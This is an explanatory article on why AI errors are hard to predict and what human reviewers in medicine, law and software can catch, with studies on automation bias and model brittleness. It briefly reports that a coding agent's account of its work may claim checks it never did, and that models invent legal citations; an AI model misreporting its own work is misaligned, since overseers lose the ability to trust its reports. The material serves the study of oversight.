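# Unpredictable AI errors and what human reviewers can catch

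## What a human reviewer is asked to catch

In human review, a person examines an AI system's output or actions and can accept, change or reject them before they take effect. Organisations use human reviewers because AI models make mistakes that nobody can fully predict, and because someone has to be accountable for the result. Radiologists review AI output in cancer screening, lawyers review it before they file a brief, and software engineers review AI-written code before it goes live.

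Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a survey of AI in medical diagnosis, that an accurate model does not by itself make the doctors who use it more accurate, so someone has to measure the doctor and the system together. The same holds for any reviewer, and what reviewers can do depends a good deal on what they are shown.

### Three arrangements in use

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a conference of at least three doctors. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system. When the software rated an examination as highly unsuspicious, a "normal" tag appeared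 in the radiologist's worklist. When it rated one as highly suspicious, an alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspect region on the image, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times; 204 of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. They also sent 8,032 examinations tagged "normal" to the conference despite the tag, and 20 of those turned out to be cancer.

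The radiologist has the full images and can compare the AI's label or outline with them. Products differ in how much else they show. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial, the AI gave risk scores from 1 to 10 to each examination and also scored the regions it marked, according to AJMC (2026). The Google system in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* draws boxes around suspicious regions but hides the scores. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), writing in *ESR Essentials* for the European Society of Breast Imaging, recommend that radiologists stay free to overrule the AI without explaining why in the report. That protects clinical judgment but can leave a hospital with no written record of why a radiologist dismissed a mark.

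A lawyer checking an AI-drafted filing gets a finished argument with citations to cases and statutes, and usually nothing shows which sentences are doubtful. The lawyer can edit any of it or refuse to sign. Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, as quoted in Law360's *ABA's 1st Generative AI Opinion Points Attys To Ethical Duties*, lawyers must correct misstatements of law and fact, misleading arguments, and "a failure to include controlling legal authority". That failure is an example of missing content, something that belongs in the output but is absent from it. A lawyer can look up every citation and still not notice that the draft omits a binding precedent. Court rules can be narrower. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, which covers only what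 is in the filing.

Filers fail even at that easier half. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in December 2025. By 10 October 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, according to Vaquill (2026). Each error got past whoever checked the filing, if anyone did, and was noticed later. The count therefore doesn't show how many fakes lawyers catch before filing or how many remain undetected in court files.

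Software engineers increasingly review the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a codebase, editing files and running tests. The engineer sees the proposed change line by line, usually with test results and the agent's own account of what it did. They can approve the change, ask for another attempt or reject it, and unlike the lawyer, they can run what they are reviewing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call the agent's account a procedural trace and describe it as "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". The agent may report that it checked a requirement when it did not.

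### Software faults and model errors

People who have worked with ordinary software bring expectations to this job that language models do not meet. A conventional program usually takes the same steps when given the same input, so an engineer can reproduce a fault, trace it and fix it for every later user. Many faults also stop the program or produce an error message. Some faults come and go with timing, and a wrong formula can sit unnoticed in a spreadsheet for years, but a reviewer can usually notice a fault and reproduce it.

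A language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so the same question can produce a wrong answer now and a right one a minute later. For this reason, Chen and colleagues ran every prompt three times and treated the runs as repeated measurements. A model's answer can also change when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as a reordered list or a different name in the same story. This is called input sensitivity. A reviewer who has seen the model handle one contract correctly therefore knows less than they might think about how it will handle a nearly identical one. And if a colleague has already pasted a wrong answer into a report, getting the right answer on a second try doesn't correct the report.

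Ezel's *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer* quotes Opinion 512's warning about "ostensibly plausible responses that have no basis in fact or reality". An invented case has party names, a court and a year, in the same format as a real one. In a person's draft, sloppy prose or a half-finished section often shows a reviewer which part needs checking, but a model can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one. Connecting the model to a database of real documents does not stop it from inventing material. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and others that found invented material at rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that do this.

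### Four outcomes

A reviewer can catch or miss the error in a wrong output, and can accept or reject a correct one. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or flags. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review, reaching the client or patient. It depends on the model as well as the reviewer, since it equals the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer misses.

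To measure a catch rate, an organisation has to know which outputs are wrong. One way is to plant known errors in the reviewer's material. The material must also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the same warning about memory tests. Someone who says "yes, I saw this one" to all 25 faces from an earlier session may have an excellent memory, or may say yes to every face, so the test must also include new faces.

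### Ability and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". In review, each output seems suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the reviewer has to settle on how suspicious an output must seem before they object. This threshold, called the criterion, reflects their response bias, or readiness to object. Their ability to discriminate is the difference between how suspicious wrong and correct outputs typically seem to them.

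Wixted's worked example compares two people on the memory test, and its figures apply directly to reviewers. Reviewer A catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of correct outputs. Reviewer B catches 98% of errors and rejects 50% of correct outputs. Suppose each checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught | 42 | 49 |
| Error missed | 8 | 1 |
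| Correct output accepted | 798 | 475 |
| Correct output rejected | 152 | 475 |
| Escape rate | 0.8% | 0.1% |

On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong items, A would score 84% and B 74%, and A would look like the better reviewer. By signal detection theory they are equally good. The measure of ability, written d′, is z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For A this gives 0.99 − (−0.99), and for B it gives 2.05 − 0, so about 2 in both cases. B just objects sooner. (The formula assumes that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Real data often depart from that, as Wixted notes, so d′ is an approximation.)

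This matters to whoever runs the review because the remedies differ. Telling A to be stricter may simply turn A into B, which would remove seven of the eight escapes but add 323 rejections of correct work. Catching more errors without rejecting more correct work requires making wrong outputs easier to tell from right ones, for example by giving reviewers better evidence or the time to use it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a general framework for human oversight of AI. They extend it to unfair outputs, where the reviewer first needs a standard for what counts as unfair.

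A reviewer can reject nearly every wrong answer and also reject most of the correct ones. Chen and colleagues asked five AI models, standing in for the reviewer, to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, each of which was either correct or contained a planted error. The customer review that exposed the error was always on screen. Across all five, the models rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations. One of them also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and that figure rose to 96% as the accompanying trace grew more detailed. Testing that model only on planted errors would have made it look close to perfect. People may well react differently to long traces, but testing them only on planted errors would also miss how often they reject correct recommendations.

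### From control rooms to automation bias

The worry about human checkers is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does little to help, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators also lose the skills they would need in an emergency because they rarely use them. The worst problem arises when a computer has the job because human judgment is not good enough for it. Checking its decisions is then what Bainbridge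 called an "impossible task", because the operator has no sound basis for doing so and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Some of this applies poorly to AI review, because a lawyer checking a draft is not watching a dial and can stop to look things up. The difficulty of judging a better decision-maker does carry over, and research on scalable oversight now addresses it by seeking ways for people to judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which a fluent wrong answer does not do.

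The terms for these reviewer errors come from research on cockpits. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence for it deserves. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong suggestion. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not point it out. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) applies nearly the same definitions to therapists who use AI. An omission error is a lapse by the reviewer, whereas missing content is a defect in the output. Both occur when a lawyer fails to notice that the output leaves out a precedent.

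Skitka's experiment put 80 students through a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions; the other half had only the gauges and the map. The aid failed to announce six of the events and recommended the wrong action for six others. Everyone with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the other instruments were always right. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without an aid, and they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. On average, they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors.

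Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid improved their responses when it was right, which was most of the time, and worsened them on the few events where it was wrong. Anyone judging a review step only by overall accuracy would see the improvement and miss the harm on those few events.

The participants were students who were also doing a joystick task, so the exact rates should not be applied to professionals at a desk. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied the question in airline-style "glass" cockpits, which have electronic displays, with pilots who flew them. Attempts to make the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after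 the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. On this evidence, a reviewer's sincere statement that they checked is weak proof that they did.

### Three questions for any review step

A reviewer can catch an error if it leaves evidence, the reviewer can get to that evidence with reasonable effort, and the reviewer looks at it. If any of these conditions isn't met, the reviewer will catch the error only by luck or through a general habit of rejecting things.

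A reviewer can catch an invented court case by searching the law reports, but a doctor who reads a wrong estimate of a patient's risk of falling ill next year may have no evidence at the time that it is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, argue that people who use AI systems often have no independent way to verify an output and so depend on the system for what they believe. They suggest giving users what philosophers call defeaters, in this case information that the system is unreliable in the specific case they are considering.

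Even when evidence exists, a reviewer needs time and effort to establish whether an output is right without relying on the output itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a limit on that effort, again with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as a number from another company or one with its digits transposed, and could look up a fixed number of source lines. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer was the same throughout, so its catch rate depended largely on how much checking it was allowed to do. Nine lookups were enough because the drafts were short and a lookup could expose the errors. If a long report contained an error in its reasoning, no set number of lookups would be sure to reveal it.

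Even evidence that is easy to check doesn't help if nobody checks it. Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty directives. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge sanctioned two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

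## Testing whether the model's errors can be predicted

A reviewer who has time for three lookups per draft has to decide which three. That works if the model's mistakes fall where the reviewer expects them, for instance on the longest contract or the rarest disease. It fails if they fall on cases that look routine. An organisation can find out which of these it faces before anyone starts reviewing, by running the model on cases whose right answers it already knows. (Measuring the reviewer's own catch rate with planted errors is a separate test.)

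### Running the test

The cases should come from the work the model will do, and people should have settled the answers without the model's help. Before anyone sees an output, the reviewers mark the cases they expect the model to get wrong. Suppose they mark 50 of 200 cases, and the model gets 20 of the 200 wrong. If 15 of those errors fall among the marked cases, the reviewers have a good idea where to look. If only five do, the reviewers did about as well as they would have by marking cases at random.

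The next step is to make several versions of each case that all have the same right answer. One might reword the question, while others add typos, make the writer sound anxious, or move the instructions from the top of the page to the bottom. Someone has to check that the changes are harmless, because deleting a word can remove a fact. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge samples of every kind of change, and three expert annotators also checked the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the cases they judged, the altered question kept all the crucial information.

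Each version then needs several runs, because the model's answers vary even when the input stays the same, and that variation can be mistaken for an effect of the change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or adding an irrelevant detail, changed the verdict 7.5% of the time. But the models also gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of the unedited posts when run repeatedly, so the 7.5% could be ordinary variation. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above that range.

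The layout of the instructions mattered most in that study. Across three layouts, such as one that asked for the explanation before the verdict, a model gave the same verdict on only 35.7% of the cases. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so these changes can't be counted as errors, and the models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old. Still, a team that edits its prompt template should assume its earlier test results no longer hold and rerun the test.

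How many repeats are enough depends on how rare an error the organisation wants to detect. Three repeats cost little but are weak evidence about any single case, because a model that fails a question 63% of the time will still get it right all three times about 5% of the time. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns data science tasks, uses about 100 repeats per prompt. With 100 repeats, an error with a 3% chance per run will appear about 95% of the time. Few organisations will pay for this on every case, but they can do it for the handful where a mistake would do the most harm.

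Many systems let the user set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Setting it to zero makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, but small changes to the input can still change the answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), 13 models answered factual and mathematical questions with the randomness switched off, and rephrasing a question still often changed the answer.

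After the runs, it helps to count changed answers and wrong answers separately. A rewording can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a different wrong one, and an error count alone would not show the second kind of change.

### Separating hard questions from unlucky wordings

A model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong may fail the same questions every time, or it may fail any question now and then, depending on how someone phrases it. Romanou and colleagues distinguish these cases by splitting the variance of the results.

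Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the share of wordings under which the model gets a particular question right. The variance within that question is p(1 − p). This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 if the model is right half the time. Averaging it over all the questions gives the part of the variance that comes from wording. The variance of p from one question to the next gives the part that comes from difficulty, and the two add up to the total:

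Var(Y) = Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)

The brittleness score is the wording part divided by the total. The invented example below uses four questions about a lease, each worded four ways.

| Question | Plain | Typos | Chatty | Reordered | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Notice period | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repair duties | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
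| Break clause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The model gets 12 of 16 answers right, or 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The last column averages 0.09375, half the total variance, so the brittleness score is 0.5. Testing only the plain wording would have given four right answers out of four.

Two other models could also score 75% on this test but need different handling. One might always get the break clause wrong and everything else right. Its brittleness would be 0, and the firm could have a person read every break clause. The other might fail each question under exactly one wording, which would make its brittleness 1, and a list of difficult questions would not help the reviewer.

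Romanou and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each kind of change, they took the version that reduced accuracy most and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The figures below, in percentage points, therefore describe a bad case rather than a typical one.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
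|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes, such as typos and spacing | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Extra characters at the start and end | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Wording accounted for more than about 25% of the variance in GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and for roughly half in most of the open-weight models. These results depend a good deal on the settings. GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning and might well have done better with more, and Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero. Each version got only one run, so ordinary run-to-run variation counts as sensitivity to wording, and the researchers treat the wording share as an upper bound. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are now about a year old or more.

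Letting Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly more stable. Under the most damaging word-level changes, its average loss was 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.38 with it.

A model can also have a high brittleness score while making few mistakes. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, more than half the variance came from wording, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to the models having largely mastered the content. If a model gets only a few answers in a hundred wrong, and those few depend on phrasing, its score will be high. These errors are harder for a reviewer to catch than one would expect from the low error rate, because they don't cluster in any obvious place.

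Surface changes cause less trouble in some tests. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), four older and mostly small models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed fairly stable when only the surface of the text changed. They did worse when instructions conflicted or a question rested on an impossible premise. A test set should therefore include some cases with contradictory paperwork, because typos and paraphrases alone would miss both problems.

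### Giving the same cases to doctors

The benchmarks in *Brittlebench* have answer keys. In much professional work, someone could object that the new wording changed the case, because a patient who sounds frantic may be sicker. One way to address this is to show the altered cases to experts as well.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, did this for medical triage. For each patient, a physician or a model answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and should get a test or referral. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases, swapping or removing the patient's gender. For patients' online posts and a set of cancer cases, they also made the tone more uncertain or more "colorful" (emotional and colloquial). Ten physicians took part, averaging 12 years of experience. Three of them read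 each original case, and their majority vote set the right answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Changing the tone to colourful lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.11 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91. MedGemma-27B, which started with the lowest accuracy, never lost more than 3.62 points under any change. Someone who picked the model with the best score on the original cases would have picked one of the less stable models.

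To address the objection about frantic patients, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. These figures average all four kinds of rewrite, so the 3.6 does not replace the 10.11. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but a small change was almost guaranteed because the analysis kept only cases where their majority recommendation held steady. This makes it poor evidence of how stable physicians are, though it is still good evidence that the models were unstable. The researchers also acknowledge that an unchanged yes or no doesn't prove that the two versions were medically equivalent.

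The errors followed some pattern. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the cases often made this worse. Knowing this doesn't let a reviewer predict which patient the model will get wrong, but it does give them reason to be more suspicious of a referral than of advice to stay at home. The tendency differed between models, though, and DeepSeek-R1-32B sometimes erred heavily toward both too much care and too little. A hospital would have to measure the tendency in its own system, especially since all five models in the study are old.

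People's judgments can be unstable too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared 36 medical students with four models from the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation. The models' recommendations depended more than the students' on the patient's gender and tone, as in the later study. The students' recommendations depended more than the models' on the format of the case. The researchers had AI models turn written case descriptions into doctor-patient conversations and then summarize those conversations. Students who read the summaries recommended self-care over 30% more and tests or referrals about 20% less than those who read the originals, while the models' recommendations barely changed on average.

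This does not show that the models read the summaries better. The conversation or the summary may have dropped a symptom, in which case it was reasonable to change the recommendation. A model can also look stable by giving everyone the same answer. In the gender and tone part of the study, the models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended tests, and if they did the same with the summaries, their recommendations could not have changed much. Also, the participants were students, and experienced doctors might have noticed what was missing. Even so, an organisation that tests its model on full records and then gives its reviewers AI-written summaries has not tested the setup it will use.

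### Errors on questions that look easy

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, a team from Valencia and Cambridge led by Lexin Zhou tested whether language models fail more often on harder questions. According to AlphaGalileo's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the models were less accurate on tasks that people found difficult, as most reviewers would probably expect, but they made some errors at every level of difficulty. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks. They were also more likely than earlier ones to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and unlike people, they did not decline more often as tasks got harder.

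Zhou's team also asked people to check the answers. These reviewers could recognise that a task was hard, but they still often marked wrong answers to it as correct, even though they could respond "I'm not sure". So a reviewer may know where errors are likely and still miss them. The main study tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, with some follow-up on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

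The most recent evidence on easy questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no expertise, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five scored 100% on a more lenient measure of whether they could solve a family when given several tries, so they were able to do these tasks but did not do them every time.

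Each family of easy questions was included only if its starting question made at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be in everyday simple requests. The exam shows that strong models still make such errors and that testers can find them by looking, but it can't show how common they are in work such as invoice processing.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions combine text with an image and 228 are text only. The failures clustered in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The model misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of them and miscounted objects in 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. If an organisation's documents contain diagrams or photographs,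 its reviewers have good reason to check those first, even when the picture looks simple.

Other work finds a similar gap between single-try and consistent accuracy in text, and its size depends heavily on the model. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5's score on instructions about how many words to write fell from 96.0% to 88.0% when it had to succeed on ten variants of a request, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports three passes by two models over the same cases in root cause analysis (working out why a system failed). The weaker model solved 32% to 36% of cases on some passes but not all, while the stronger one did so for only 7% to 8%. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, so most of its advantage came from solving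 cases on every pass.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Statisticians have long split error into bias and variance, and the split explains which mistakes a reviewer could find by asking the model again. Bias is how far the average answer lies from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg, and two models each calculate it four times. The first model answers 90 every time, so its bias is −10 and its variance is 0. The second gives 90, 110, 90 and 110, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. The mean squared error is 100 in both cases. But someone who runs the second model twice has a fair chance of seeing two different doses and stopping to check, while rerunning the first gives no sign of an error because the dose is always the same.

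Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study what kind of mistakes AI models make. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when the mistakes are random. In a multiple-choice test, they describe bias as a tendency to pick one specific wrong option and variance as a tendency to switch between options. They tested models that were at the frontier in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations.

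The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted, which is especially relevant to long agent runs. As models got larger, incoherence fell on easy tasks but stayed the same or rose on hard ones. This is compatible with the stronger model in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* being much steadier, because incoherence measures the share of error that is random. A better model can make far fewer errors, both random and systematic, while a larger share of those that remain is random.

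That would be fairly good news for review, because random errors leave a trace. Two techniques use it. Self-consistency takes several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. *One Run Is Not Enough* notes that it works well for arithmetic and common reasoning tasks but that nobody designed it for open-ended work, where two good answers may share hardly a sentence. Semantic entropy gets around part of this problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how spread out they are. If ten answers about a filing deadline include "three years", "3 yrs" and "within three years of the breach", those three go into one group. With p as the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

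H = −Σ p log₂ p

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, H is about 1.49, and a person should look up the deadline.

This kind of spread can also show that a model is sensitive to changes in its input, without anyone having to write variants. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of 200 unedited posts 15 times and computed a simpler entropy over fixed verdict categories. When they edited the posts, the verdict tended to change more often for those with higher entropy. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model, which is strong enough to help decide what to check first but too weak to justify skipping the rest.

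Neither technique can flag an error that the model makes every time. An entropy of 0 means that the model's answers all agree, and the model that always answers 90 mg has an entropy of 0. Taking the most common answer makes this worse in one respect, since it removes the disagreement that might have alerted someone. Hägele and colleagues found that combining samples reduced the variance part of the error, but it does not change the bias.

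*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) shows how ordinary such errors can be. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of typically 37 words, and answered each version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points but barely changed consistency. On an index where 1 means the same answer all five times, models that had to explain their answers scored 0.878 without the passage and 0.869 with it. The models also tended to rate the problems as easier when the passage was included, so their difficulty ratings are a bad guide for reviewers.

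All the runs used temperature zero, which favours repetition, so more varied sampling might have exposed some of the errors. Even at this setting, models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers varied. A reviewer may therefore learn more from asking the same question twice when using a reasoning model.

A review step that sends only inconsistent answers to a person will miss the errors that the model repeats. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the correct ones change when the model runs again. The reviewer gets 125 outputs, almost a quarter of them wrong, so checking them is worthwhile. But nobody checks the other 875, which include 20 errors. Running the model more often won't find those 20 if it gives the same answer every time. To find them, someone has to check the outputs against a separate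 source, such as the lease or the patient's record.

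## Finding out whether an error leaves evidence a reviewer can use

An organisation that has tested its model can sort the wrong answers it found by what a reviewer would need to notice each one. Some errors show in the output itself, such as a total that doesn't match the figures above it. Others show only when someone compares the output with a source, such as a contract or a lab result. The rest show only when someone redoes the work. Sorting the errors this way gives an upper limit on the share that reviewers can catch, however careful they are.

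### A discharge summary with three mistakes

Suppose an AI system drafts a discharge summary, the letter a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor after a stay. The patient had a hip replacement on 3 March and went home on 16 March with apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The surgeon prescribed 2.5 mg twice a day, but the draft gives the dose as 25 mg twice a day, a figure that appears nowhere in the record. The draft also dates the operation 13 March and leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy.

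A pharmacist would probably question the dose without opening the record, because it is ten times what patients usually take after this operation. The wrong date looks plausible because it falls within the stay, as the correct one does, and only the operation note shows which is right. If the letter asks the family doctor to stop the tablets 35 days after the operation, the wrong date will make the patient take them for ten days too long.

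Nothing in the letter suggests that an allergy is missing. If the allergy is recorded only in a clinic letter from 2019, the reviewer has to repeat the search that the AI got wrong, by reading through the old notes or asking the patient. The times below are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Error | What exposes it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of 25 mg | Knowing the usual dose | A few seconds |
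| Operation dated 13 March | The operation note | 1 minute |
| Missing penicillin allergy | The old notes, or the patient | 15 minutes |

Suppose that testing found 100 errors in letters like this one. A trained reader could see 20 of them on the page, 50 required checking an entry in the record, and 30 were things the AI had left out. Reviewers who only read the letters will catch at most 20% of the errors, apart from lucky guesses. If they also compare every dose, date and result with the record, the limit rises to 70%, and telling them to read more carefully won't raise it further.

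Whoever does the sorting already knows what is wrong, and an error looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. It is safer to give the letters to a colleague who doesn't know where the errors are, first without the record and then with it, and to note what they find each time.

The same kind of mistake can need different checks. If the AI had written 5 mg, which is a normal dose of apixaban for some other conditions, the pharmacist would have needed the medication chart to notice the error. The hospital can also change which check an error needs. If its template has a compulsory allergy box, anyone can see when the box is empty. But a box that contains only "latex" looks complete even when penicillin is missing.

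Some sentences have no entry to compare them with. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that a reviewer of general-purpose AI must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, because each calls for a different standard. For example, "The patient can manage stairs" might report a physiotherapist's test or be the AI's guess from the rest of the notes.

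### Cheap and expensive checks on legal filings

Legal filings contain the same range of errors, and an invented case is usually the easiest to find. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a judge in an immigration bond dispute who looked for a case called *Taylor v. Hott* and found an unrelated arbitration case instead. The judge also found no federal case containing the quoted language.

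Looking up a case by name can confirm that it exists but won't reveal an invented quotation attributed to it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports on a maritime dispute in which a law firm admitted that its AI tool had attributed two invented quotations to real, relevant decisions. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to open each decision and search for the quoted words.

A misstated holding, meaning a wrong account of what a court decided, takes even longer to check. The quotation may be accurate but come from a passage where the judge sets out the losing side's argument, so the reviewer has to read enough of the opinion to tell whose view the passage states.

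Reviewers usually need to do fresh research to find an omitted controlling authority, a precedent that the court must follow. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, argues that the only way to find such a gap is to "redo the work the tool was meant to perform". (Williams calls the gap an error of omission, a term that automation-bias research uses for the reviewer's lapse.) This is slightly too strong, because a specialist may notice from earlier research that the leading case is missing, and the other side's brief may cite it. But on the day of filing, a generalist has neither that knowledge nor the other side's brief, and even a specialist can miss a ruling from last month.

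Williams contrasts this with technology-assisted review, in which software picks the relevant documents out of a fixed collection during a lawsuit. People can sample the documents the software rejected and estimate how many relevant ones it missed. A brief has no set of rejected precedents to sample. The discharge summary falls in between, because the patient's record is finite and a reviewer can search all of it for allergies, but the search won't find an allergy that nobody recorded.

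When a check takes too much work, Williams says a lawyer can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts that someone can verify, redo everything, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk. The last option is probably the most tempting, because full checking can use up most of the time the tool saved. A lawyer who chooses it should at least know which errors they have not looked for.

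### How invented cases got past a prosecutor and a judge

Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor opposing her, used AI software to draft her briefs and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and did not verify the citations it produced. In September 2025 the trial judge denied Payne's request in an order that Leslie had largely prepared.

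The false citations came up at the appeal hearing in March 2026. The Chief Justice counted at least five cases that do not exist and at least five more that do not support the point, including three invented quotations (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Payne's lawyer, who had good reason to look for flaws in the other side's filings, told the justices that he had not noticed the false citations either (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court*, 2026).

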